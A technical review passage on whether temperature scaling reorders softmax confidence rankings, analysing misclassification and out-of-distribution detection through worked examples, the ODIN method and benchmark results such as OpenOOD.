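| Input | Gaps | Smallest gap | m_T at T = 1 | m_T at T = 2 | m_T at T = 10 | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
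| P (right) | 4, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 5.38 | 6.49 | 8.13 | 8.50 |
| Q (right) | 4, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 5.05 | 5.29 | 5.46 | 5.50 |
| R (wrong) | 0.5, 12, 12, 12 | 0.5 | 1.89 | 3.25 | 7.69 | 9.13 |
| U (unfamiliar) | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

For R, the network gives two classes nearly equal logits and the other three much lower ones. It predicts the wrong one of the two. For U, the top logit exceeds all the others by the same moderate amount. R has the smallest runner-up gap of the four inputs and the largest mean gap, so its place in the ranking depends heavily on T.

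| | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on P | 0.982 | 0.865 | 0.360 |
| Confidence on Q | 0.975 | 0.778 | 0.301 |
| Confidence on R | 0.622 | 0.560 | 0.350 |
| Confidence on U | 0.834 | 0.528 | 0.252 |
| AUROC, OOD detection | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC, misclassification detection | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The AUROC for OOD detection compares the confidence on each of the three familiar inputs, P, Q and R, with the confidence on U. At T = 1, the confidence is higher on P and Q than on U, but not on R, so two of the three pairs are in the correct order. At T = 2, the confidence on R is also higher than on U, so all three pairs are in the correct order. Misclassification detection leaves out U and compares the correct predictions, P and Q, with the wrong one, R. P and Q both have higher confidence than R at T = 1 and T = 2, but by T = 10 the confidence on R is higher than on Q.

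For these inputs, a moderate increase in T improves OOD detection without harming misclassification detection. If T rises above about 16, R also passes P in the ranking, and the AUROC for misclassification detection drops to 0. Lowering T below 1 does not change the ranking, because R is already last.

These results depend on the gaps. If the wrong answer had gaps of 3, 3, 3 and 3 and the unfamiliar input had R's gaps, raising T would move the unfamiliar input up the ranking and harm OOD detection. The formula shows how inputs move relative to each other, but only measurements on real networks can show whether mistakes tend to have gaps like R's and unfamiliar inputs tend to have gaps like U's.

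### When two inputs swap places

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the exact condition for a swap. Write S(T) for the sum Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ/T), so that the confidence is 1 / (1 + S(T)). Two inputs can change places only at a temperature where

S₁(T) = S₂(T)

They illustrate this with two inputs and three classes. The first input has the logits −2, −3 and −3, so its gaps are 1 and 1. The second has the logits 0, −0.1 and −3, so its gaps are 0.1 and 3. The first input has the higher confidence at T = 1, 0.576 against 0.512, but the second has the higher confidence at T = 3, 0.428 against 0.411. The two confidences are equal at about T = 1.72.

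Two inputs never change order if one input's gaps, sorted by size, are all at least as large as the other's, because its S(T) is then never larger. P therefore stays above Q at every temperature, and both stay above U. The order must change at some temperature if one input has a larger smallest gap but a smaller mean gap than the other, because that input ranks higher at very low temperatures and lower at very high ones. This happens between R and each of the other three inputs, with R passing U at about T = 1.8, Q at about 4.0 and P at about 16.

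With four or more classes, two inputs can swap ranks and then swap back as T increases. For example, an input with gaps of 1.1, 2 and 12 ranks above one with gaps of 1, 6 and 6 at T = 0.1, below it at T = 1, and above it again at T = 20.

Rabanser and Papernot conclude from their condition that temperature scaling can improve selective classification only for a "vanishingly small subset of inputs", those that satisfy the equality. This does not follow, because the equality gives only the temperature at which a pair swaps, where the two inputs are tied. A given T reorders every pair that swapped between 1 and T and did not swap back. In the example above, no two inputs are tied at T = 10, but two of the six pairs have swapped since T = 1.

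Two curves can intersect somewhere in a range of temperatures without finely tuned logits. Rabanser and Papernot also say that fine tuning is necessary for an intersection, but this is true only of an intersection at one particular temperature. For example, changing R's smallest gap from 0.5 to 0.6 would move its crossings slightly and remove none of them.

A calculation suggests that swaps need not be rare. Suppose a network has three classes and the two gaps of each input are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The mean gap is the sum of two parts, the smallest gap and half the difference between the two gaps. For this distribution, the two parts are independent and have the same distribution. Ranking two inputs by mean gap gives a different order from ranking them by smallest gap when one input has the larger first part, the other has the larger second part, and the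 inputs differ more in the second part than in the first. The first two conditions hold for half of all pairs, and the third holds for half of those. A quarter of all pairs therefore swap between the lowest temperatures and the highest.

Real gaps do not follow this distribution, and going from T = 1 to T = 1.5 covers only part of the range, so the share of pairs that swap has to be measured. Misclassification AUROC is the fraction of pairs of a right and a wrong answer that are in the correct order, so the size of a change in it is a lower bound on the share of those pairs that swapped. In tests by Cattelan and Silva, tuning T alone raised the AUROC of EfficientNet-V2-XL, an ImageNet classifier, from 0.773 to 0.861, but barely changed that of VGG16, an older network. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, at least 8.7% of these pairs therefore swapped. The VGG16 result is harder to interpret because swaps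 in opposite directions cancel in the AUROC.

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, provide further evidence. An early-exit network has extra classifiers at intermediate layers and stops computing as soon as one of them is confident enough. Stopping is right if the current answer is correct or if no later classifier would be correct. Kubaty and colleagues used AUROC, averaged over the classifiers in each network, to measure how well confidence identified these cases.

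| Network | Data | AUROC before scaling | AUROC after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| ViT-Small | ImageNet | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Temperature scaling does not change any predictions, so it cannot have changed which stops were right. The gains must come from a change in how the predictions are ranked. They are small compared with the drop in calibration error, from between 0.16 and 0.21 to 0.02 in all three networks.

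Rabanser and Papernot may still be right that scaling usually has little practical effect on the ranking. It left the E-AURC of their three CIFAR-100 networks largely unchanged. But they showed this only for those networks at those temperatures, and one could not have predicted it from the swap condition alone.

### Scores that the temperature cannot reorder

Some confidence scores are computed directly from the logits (the model's raw scores), without the softmax, and T does not change how they rank inputs. Two examples from Cattelan and Silva are the maximum logit and the logit margin, which is the difference between the two largest logits. Scaling divides either score by the same T for every input, so the order stays the same.

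As T goes to zero, the ranking by maximum softmax probability approaches the ranking by logit margin. For the four inputs above, the margin is 4 for P and Q, 3 for U and 0.5 for R. Its AUROC is therefore 2/3 for OOD detection and 1 for misclassification detection at every temperature.

The gaps between an input's logits determine its maximum softmax probability at a given T, but not its maximum logit. Adding 10 to every logit of one input raises its maximum logit by 10 but leaves the gaps, and therefore the softmax probabilities, unchanged. The maximum logit can therefore rank inputs in an order that the maximum softmax probability does not produce at any T.

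A study that uses one of these scores cannot detect an effect of temperature on ranking. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tests language models on multiple-choice questions. It fits T to improve the calibration of the option probabilities but measures ranking by the margin between the top two log-scores, so its AUROC must be the same before and after scaling. The maximum softmax probability might not rank the answers equally well at both temperatures.

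With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can generally reorder predictions ranked by scores calculated from the softmax probabilities, such as entropy or the softmax margin (the largest probability minus the second largest). With two classes, both scores depend only on the gap between the two logits, so changing T cannot reorder the predictions.

The softmax margin responds to temperature in its own way. It equals

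s_T × (1 − exp(−g/T))

where g is the smallest gap. At a very high T, s_T is close to 1/K for every input and the second factor is close to g/T, so the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. At a very low T it approaches the same ranking. The softmax margin thus depends mainly on the runner-up at both extremes, whereas the maximum softmax probability depends on all the classes equally at a high T.

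Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, tested the softmax margin as a score for separating correct from incorrect predictions on ten small networks trained on CIFAR-10, varying only the temperature.

| T | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.784 |

The AUROC fell by 0.057, so on average at least 5.7% of the pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer swapped order. Most of the fall came before T = 10. The levelling off after that fits the formula, because the ranking barely changes once it is close to the ranking by logit margin. The same fall can't be assumed for the maximum softmax probability, which approaches a different ranking.

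### Why scaling is not a monotone map of confidence

*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that applying a strictly increasing function to confidence, such as squaring it, never changes AUROC. This supports part of an argument researchers often make, that temperature scaling is a monotone transformation and so cannot affect ranking.

The argument fails because, with three or more classes, the new confidence is not a function of the old confidence at all. Consider two inputs on which a network has a confidence of exactly 0.6:

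| Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.5 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.818 | 0.600 | 0.464 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.703 | 0.600 | 0.517 |

At T = 2, the two inputs' confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.464 for the first and 0.517 for the second, so scaled confidence doesn't depend on the original confidence alone. It also depends on how the remaining 0.4 is divided among the other classes. The second input scores higher at T = 2 because one of its other classes has a probability near zero. The order reverses at T = 0.5 because the first input's second most likely class has a lower probability than the second input's.

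Cacioli traces the confusion to the difference between logits and confidence. Temperature scaling is monotone for the logits, since dividing them all by T preserves their order. Confidence is a nonlinear function of all the logits, so predictions ranked by confidence are not guaranteed to keep the same order. Kubaty and colleagues make the same correction with a toy example of three images and four classes, where the images' order by confidence changes at T = 0.3 and T = 3.

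The usual claim that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions is correct in two-class problems. Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2024) make this claim in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, which covers only binary classification. They suggest extending their measures to more classes by treating each class in turn against all the rest. The ranking result would no longer hold if the probabilities came from one softmax over all the classes, because each class's probability would still depend on several logit differences.

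Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, makes the claim about a program that labels each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. The claim is true of the predicted probability because there are only two labels. But Maganti uses a different quantity, the disagreement among several predictions for the same pixel, to decide which pixels to refer to a person. Scaling would not change how pixels rank by disagreement if it were applied after the predictions were combined. If each prediction were scaled separately, the disagreement could shrink more for some pixels than for others, even with two labels, and the ranking could change.

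Rabanser and Papernot explain that temperature scaling can reorder softmax confidences, but in their experiments they still label it "monotone probability calibration" and cite its weak results as a limit of monotone methods. Isotonic regression is a better example of a monotone method. It maps old confidences to new ones with a curve that never falls, so it cannot rank a less confident input above a more confident one, though it can create ties where the curve is flat.

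Temperature scaling can also create ties through rounding. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a two-class confidence is stored as exactly 1 once the logit gap exceeds about 37 times T. At T = 0.1, all inputs with gaps above 3.7 would have the same stored confidence, and a program that calculated AUROC from these values could report a change that would not occur in exact arithmetic. Ranking inputs by the logit gap instead of the confidence avoids this problem.

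With more than two classes, the only way to be sure of the ranking after scaling is to measure it again. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports AURC separately for the raw and the scaled probabilities because "scaling need not preserve confidence ordering".

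## Why does a high temperature help to detect unfamiliar inputs?

A high temperature helps if familiar inputs have a larger mean logit gap than unfamiliar ones, because at a high enough T the ranking depends almost entirely on the mean gap. The idea comes from ODIN, a detector that Liang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2018. They tried temperatures up to 1,000, far above the values that calibrate a network. On several test sets, most of the unfamiliar images that had passed as familiar no longer did, but the gains were small when the unfamiliar images were new classes of the same kind of photograph. The researchers' explanation for the gains depends on how trained networks distribute their logits.

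### How ODIN works

ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) uses a trained classifier without changing its weights. It processes each image in five steps.

1. Run the network and calculate the maximum softmax probability at temperature T.
2. Work out, for every pixel value, whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise this probability.
3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises it.
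4. Run the network on the changed image and calculate the maximum softmax probability again, at the same T.
5. Accept the image as familiar if the result is above a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass.

In symbols, step 3 replaces the image x with

x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log s_T(x))

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The classifier still takes its answer from the original image, so ODIN doesn't change any predictions. It does need a gradient and a second run of the network for every image.

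Step 3 raises the score of every image and helps only because it raises the scores of familiar images more. For a small ε, the logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones with the same score. When ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

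Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature to minimise FPR95 on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, rather than to calibrate confidence. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. For every set of natural images except one, the best temperature was 1,000, the highest they tried. At that temperature, a network with ten classes gives nearly every image a confidence of about 0.10, even if it is right 95% of the time, so confidence is useless as a probability. The detector uses only the tiny differences between these confidences.

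### What is left of the softmax at a high temperature

When T is much larger than the logit gaps, each exponential in the confidence formula is close to the first three terms of its Taylor series:

exp(−gⱼ/T) ≈ 1 − gⱼ/T + gⱼ²/(2T²)

Liang and colleagues define two averages over the K − 1 classes other than the predicted one:

U₁ = (1/(K−1)) Σⱼ gⱼ

U₂ = (1/(K−1)) Σⱼ gⱼ²

U₁ is the mean gap and U₂ is the mean squared gap. Putting the series into the confidence formula gives

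s_T ≈ 1 / (K − ((K−1)/T) × (U₁ − U₂/(2T)))

K and T are the same for every image, so the ranking of images depends only on U₁ − U₂/(2T). An image ranks higher when its mean gap, U₁, is larger and lower when its mean squared gap, U₂, is larger.

The mean squared gap, U₂, equals U₁² plus the variance of the gaps. If two images have the same mean gap, the one with more uneven gaps therefore has the larger U₂ and the lower confidence. Raising T shrinks this penalty, which is U₂/(2T). For gaps of about 10, U₁ is 10 and U₂ is about 100, so the penalty is 5 at T = 10, 0.5 at T = 100 and 0.05 at T = 1,000. The penalty is already small at T = 100, which fits the experiments, in which detection improved as T rose but hardly changed above about 100.

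Liang and colleagues also prove that without any change to the input, the detection error approaches a constant as T grows without limit. The proof uses the exact limit

T × (K − 1/s_T) → (K−1) × U₁

The constant depends only on the distributions of the mean gap for familiar and unfamiliar images. It is not necessarily small, or even smaller than the error at T = 1.

The mean gap equals K/(K−1) times the difference between the maximum logit and the mean of all the logits. Ranking images at a very high temperature is therefore the same as ranking them by maximum logit minus mean logit, which requires no temperature. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a large T as transforming the softmax score "back to the logit space". This is correct unless it is read as meaning the maximum logit alone, which can rank images differently.

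### Why the ranking favors familiar images

The formula alone doesn't imply that familiar images score higher, so Liang and colleagues also rely on two patterns they measured in a 100-layer DenseNet image network trained on CIFAR-10. First, the mean gap tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for unfamiliar ones. Second, when a familiar and an unfamiliar image had similar mean gaps, the familiar one tended to have a much larger mean squared gap, which means its gaps were more uneven.

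In their example, a network is given a photograph of a dog. Its largest logit is for dog, the logit for cat is not much lower, and those for car and truck are much lower. They suggest that this is because dogs in CIFAR-10 look much like cats and nothing like vehicles. An image from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, also produces one large logit, but the other logits are close together.

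*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in networks with many classes, where the softmax divides its probability among classes that look alike. A familiar image can then get low confidence because its exact class is hard to determine (*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021).

The following example uses made-up numbers to illustrate how a higher temperature corrects this. Suppose a network has ten classes. The dog picture has a gap of 2 to cat and 12 to each of the other eight classes, while an unfamiliar picture has a gap of 6 to all nine other classes.

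| | Dog | Unfamiliar picture |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 10.9 | 6.0 |
| U₂ | 128.4 | 36.0 |
| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.881 | 0.978 |
| Confidence at T = 5 | 0.417 | 0.269 |
| Confidence at T = 100 | 0.1102 | 0.1055 |
| Confidence at T = 1,000 | 0.1010 | 0.1005 |

At T = 1, the dog picture loses enough probability to the cat class that the unfamiliar picture scores higher. At higher temperatures, the eight distant classes affect the scores more, and the dog picture scores higher.

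The two pictures swap places at about T = 1.85. The approximation U₁ − U₂/(2T) puts the swap at about T = 9.5 instead, because the Taylor series is inaccurate when the gaps are larger than T. The approximation explains well why the gains level off, but it can greatly overstate the temperature needed.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification*, give an argument that needs no approximation. If a familiar and an unfamiliar input have the same confidence at T = 1, but the familiar one has more uneven logits below the largest, then the familiar input's confidence is at least as high as the other's at any T above 1. Let aⱼ = exp(−gⱼ), where gⱼ is the gap between the largest logit and logit j. Since the two inputs have equal confidence at T = 1, their aⱼ have the same sum. At temperature T, each aⱼ becomes aⱼ^(1/T), which is a concave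 function of aⱼ when T is above 1. For a fixed sum of the aⱼ, the sum of the aⱼ^(1/T) is therefore largest when the aⱼ are all equal, and a larger sum means a lower confidence.

This argument holds if the more uneven set of aⱼ can be turned into the more even one by repeatedly moving small amounts from larger values to smaller ones. A higher variance isn't enough. When T is below 1, the function is convex and the conclusion reverses, so the same pattern in the logits would make such a temperature harmful.

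Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, a language network, which had to identify what users of an automated assistant wanted and reject requests of unknown kinds. Most of the benefit came soon after T rose above 1, and they conclude that a very large temperature is unnecessary. On their four datasets, the AUROC of ODIN was only 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary maximum softmax probability.

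### If the patterns fail

The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a trained network will show either pattern. If unfamiliar inputs had more uneven logits than familiar ones, raising T would move them up the ranking and make detection worse. If both groups were equally uneven, T would make little difference. If unfamiliar inputs had the larger mean gap, a very high T would rank most of them above the familiar ones, making detection worse than guessing.

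Proofs that a high temperature helps must assume something about the logits. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) studies models that classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. It proves that a softmax with a moderately high temperature wrongly accepts fewer unfamiliar images than the largest raw similarity score does. The proof assumes that for unfamiliar images, the mean gap exceeds the smallest gap by less than a fixed amount, which means that the scores other than the largest are fairly even, much like the TinyImageNet picture's.

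More recent measurements support the pattern in the mean gap. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model. This group is different from the one that invented ODIN. Familiar images had higher maximum logits than unfamiliar ones and lower logits for the other classes. The paper proposed using the mean gap as a detection score, called LogitGap.

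They also found a drawback to averaging over every class. Most classes are unrelated to a given image, and their logits are similar for familiar and unfamiliar images, so they mainly add noise. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, FPR95 was best when the average covered roughly the top 20% to 50% of classes, and worse when it covered fewer or more. A very high temperature weights all classes equally, so it probably isn't the best choice when there are many classes.

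Liang, Hou and colleagues also state a theorem that if T is above 2(K−1), LogitGap never accepts more unfamiliar inputs than the softmax score does. This can't be true for all data. With three classes, the condition is T > 4. Suppose all familiar inputs have gaps of 5 and 5, and all unfamiliar ones have gaps of 0.1 and 10. The unfamiliar inputs have the larger mean gap, 5.05 against 5, so LogitGap accepts all of them at any threshold that accepts the familiar ones. At T = 5, the softmax confidence is 0.576 for the familiar inputs and 0.473 for the unfamiliar ones, so a threshold between these values separates them. They also claim that LogitGap's advantage grows with T, but the two rankings become the same as T increases, so any advantage must eventually disappear.

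### Pixels on the borders of objects

The same effect also appears in networks that label every pixel of an image. In a street scene, the labels might be road, car and building, and an outlier is an object of an unknown class, such as a box lying on the road. Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić (2020), in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, noticed that the network usually had low confidence at pixels on the border between two objects, so the detector wrongly flagged them as outliers.

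A border pixel typically has two dominant logits, one for each of the neighboring objects, and much smaller logits for the other classes. In the outlier pixels that the detector missed, the logits below the largest were more even. Grcić and colleagues point out that raising the temperature lowers confidence more at such pixels than at border pixels.

For example, suppose a network has 12 classes. A pixel at the border between two objects has a top logit that is 0.5 above the logit of the neighboring object's class and 10 above each of the other ten. An outlier pixel has a top logit that is 2.9 above all the others. At T = 1, both pixels have a confidence of about 0.62. At T = 10, the border pixel's confidence is 0.178 and the outlier's is 0.108, so a threshold can separate them.

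Grcić and colleagues compared T = 1 with T = 10 on four datasets. They measured average precision, the share of flagged pixels that really are outliers, averaged over different thresholds. The scores are low partly because outliers are rare. In Fishyscapes Lost & Found, for example, they make up only 0.2% of the pixels.

| Dataset | Average precision at T = 1 | Average precision at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
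| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| Vistas-NP | 9.3% | 16.2% |
| WD-Pascal | 14.1% | 20.5% |
| StreetHazards | 8.6% | 12.1% |

Average precision rose on all four datasets, but on StreetHazards the FPR95 worsened from 26.1% to 29.1%. The researchers chose T = 10 because it gave the best outlier detection on a single held-out image. They had also trained the network to give even probabilities to artificial outliers pasted into street scenes. This may have strengthened the pattern that makes a higher temperature helpful, so a network without this training might gain less.

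*Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (2023) reports a similar pattern in border pixels, whose maximum logit may be unremarkable but whose minimum logit is still very low. The paper therefore uses the difference between the maximum and minimum logits as one of its scores to separate uncertain familiar pixels from outliers.

### ODIN's results in 2018

Liang and colleagues compared ODIN with Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, which uses the maximum softmax probability at T = 1 and leaves the image unchanged. They used DenseNet and two versions of another image network, Wide ResNet. Most of the unfamiliar images came from TinyImageNet and two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN. The researchers either cut a random patch of 32 by 32 pixels from each picture ("crop") or shrank the whole picture to that size ("resize"). The table shows some of the results.

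| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (crop) | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (crop) | 38.9% | 23.4% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (crop) | 67.8% | 17.3% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
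| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% | 81.8% | 99.6% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% | 76.6% | 77.8% |

The first row shows the best-known result. The Wide ResNet gained much less on the same images, although it was the more accurate classifier (3.7% error against 4.8%). Some of the gains also look larger in FPR95 than in AUROC. For the Wide ResNet, FPR95 fell by 15.5 points but AUROC rose by only 1.3.

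The network often misclassifies the familiar images that ODIN rejects. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images, DenseNet correctly classified 98.5% of the accepted images but only about 82% of the rejected ones. The rejected fifth therefore contained roughly three quarters of its mistakes.

### How much comes from the temperature alone

ODIN's main results combine temperature scaling with the change to the image. Liang and colleagues also varied T without changing the image (ε = 0), using networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that a higher temperature improved detection. For LSUN (crop), the best setting was T = 1,000 with no change to the image, so the temperature alone reduced DenseNet's FPR95 on that set from 39.3% to 8.7%.

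Liang and colleagues tested how well settings transfer by tuning T and ε on one set of unfamiliar images and measuring FPR95 on the others. For the other sets, the results allow a rough split between the effect of temperature and the effect of changing the image. The middle column below uses the settings tuned on LSUN (crop), assumed here to be T = 1,000 and ε = 0 again. The last column uses the settings tuned on TinyImageNet (crop), which include a change to the image. All figures are for DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

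| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, temperature alone | FPR95, temperature and image change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN (crop) | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN (resize) | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

On this reading, the temperature accounted for 28.1 of the 30.4 points of improvement on TinyImageNet (crop), or 92%. Its share was about 80% on both resized sets and on iSUN. On LSUN (crop), changing the image made detection worse. The temperature's share was smaller for the Wide ResNet, between 58% and 76% on the four sets where changing the image helped. These shares depend on the order of the two steps. Changing the image also helped at T = 1, so its share would be larger if it came first.

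The temperature contributed nothing to some of the largest improvements. For DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature for detecting noise was 1, so changing the image alone reduced FPR95 on Gaussian noise from 95.4% to 0.2%.

### New classes in the same kind of photograph

For their hardest test, Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the classes in CIFAR-100 and used images from the other 20 as unfamiliar inputs. Both groups came from the same dataset, so they differed in subject but not in style or image quality.

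In this test, DenseNet's FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%, and the two Wide ResNets' fell from 80.4% to 78.3% and from 82.4% to 78.4%. The best temperature was 1 for all three networks, so these gains came from the change to the image.

The expected patterns can fail. Liang and colleagues compared DenseNet's logits for an apple, which was a familiar class, and a red pepper, which was not. The two sets of logits were very similar, and in both, the second and third largest logits were close to the largest. The pepper shares features with some of the familiar classes, so its logits are as uneven as those of a familiar image, and raising the temperature does not help to tell the two apart.

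Detection tended to be worse on test sets that were more like the training images. By one statistical measure of the distance between image collections, the cropped TinyImageNet pictures were 0.41 from CIFAR-100, the resized ones were 0.088 from it, and the 80 classes were only 0.057 from the other 20. Random crops often show only a fragment of an object or scene, so a detector can do well on them without being good at detecting new classes.

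### Settings chosen with unfamiliar images

In the main experiments, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each unfamiliar set, chose T and ε on them, and tested on the rest. An engineer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't do this. The transfer test partly addresses this problem. For DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets, including two sets of pure noise, led to the same FPR95 of 4.3% on TinyImageNet (crop), and the seventh led to 6.6%. But every setting was chosen on some set of unfamiliar images.

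Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, object that no sample can cover the full range of possible unfamiliar images, so the choice of sample can bias the detector. They tested a version of ODIN tuned without unfamiliar images. It fixes T at 1,000 and picks the ε that most raises the scores of familiar images.

The results depended on the training data. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, this version had a higher AUROC than the baseline on all eight unfamiliar sets. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it had a lower AUROC than the baseline on five of the eight, including TinyImageNet (crop), where AUROC fell from 92.1% to 88.2%. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, it did worse than the baseline on all six sets of natural images. On photographs of house numbers, the ResNet-34's AUROC fell from 87.7% to 63.9%.

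These losses may be due to ε, the size of the change to each image, rather than the temperature. The smallest ε in the search by Hsu and colleagues was 0.0025, although they could halve the value they found. The best values for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments were between 0 and 0.0014, so the new version may have changed the images too much. The losses still show that ODIN's 2018 results depended on careful tuning. Liang, Hou and colleagues also found that ODIN did worse than the ordinary maximum softmax probability for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 64% against 37%.

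Hsu and colleagues also separated new classes from new styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 kinds of objects from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of objects in photographs, sketches and simple drawings. They tested the baseline and their version of ODIN on other parts of the collection.

| Test images | What is new | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, ODIN without tuning on unfamiliar images |
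|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of other objects | Class | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| Sketches of the same objects | Style | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Sketches of other objects | Class and style | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Simple drawings of the same objects | Style | 78.8% | 96.4% |
| Simple drawings of other objects | Class and style | 80.5% | 96.9% |

ODIN was better than the baseline whenever the style changed and worse when only the classes changed. A sketch of a familiar object still counts as in-distribution, so a detector should not reject it. The photographs of other objects are therefore the cleanest test, and a high temperature showed no benefit on them or on the split of CIFAR-100.

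## Does the gain hold on large benchmarks and at the calibrating temperature?

The temperature that calibrates a network is usually much closer to 1 than the T = 1,000 used in ODIN, so ODIN's success does not show that calibration helps a network detect unfamiliar inputs. On large benchmarks, the calibrating temperature has improved detection slightly over T = 1. Very high temperatures have given larger improvements on images that look quite different from the training data, but there is little sign that they help with images that look similar to it.

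### The calibrating temperature on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared T = 1, the calibrating temperature and ODIN on the same networks in their OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. They trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the full ImageNet, they used one pretrained ResNet-50.

They divided the unfamiliar images into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also show specific objects, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's classes are too varied for a split by subject, so its near group contains the two sets on which detectors did worst. These are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected images.

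| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, T = 1 | AUROC, calibrating T | Change | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03% | 88.09% | +0.06 | 82.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73% | 90.97% | +0.24 | 87.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27% | 80.90% | +0.63 | 79.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76% | 78.74% | +0.98 | 79.28% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34% | 83.69% | +0.35 | 80.27% |
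| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13% | 90.82% | +0.69 | 91.71% |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.02% | 77.14% | +1.12 | 74.75% |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.23% | 87.56% | +2.33 | 89.47% |

The calibrating temperature improved AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 points on average, and always by more on the far group than on the near one. The CIFAR-10 gains are smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.52 points. The ImageNet gains are the largest, but they come from a single network.

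ODIN did worse than T = 1 on all four near groups and better on three of the four far groups. ODIN also changes each image, so the losses may not be due to its temperature. The maximum logit, which uses no temperature, followed a similar pattern on ImageNet, beating the calibrated score on the far group (89.57% against 87.56%) but not on the near group (76.46% against 77.14%).

Zhang and colleagues do not report the fitted temperatures. Ordinary ResNets are usually overconfident, so most of these temperatures were probably above 1.

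Other methods gain much more on the far group. ASH, which removes a large part of the activations in a late layer, reached 95.74% on ImageNet's far group but only 78.17% on the near group, about one point more than the calibrated softmax.

The choice of familiar test images also affects the AUROC more than calibration does. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of familiar classes to the ImageNet test, the AUROC at T = 1 fell from 76.02% to 60.79% for the near group and from 85.23% to 72.32% for the far group. A detector should accept these images because their classes are familiar, but the classifier's confidence on them is often as low as on images of unfamiliar classes.

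### A temperature of 2 on 525 networks

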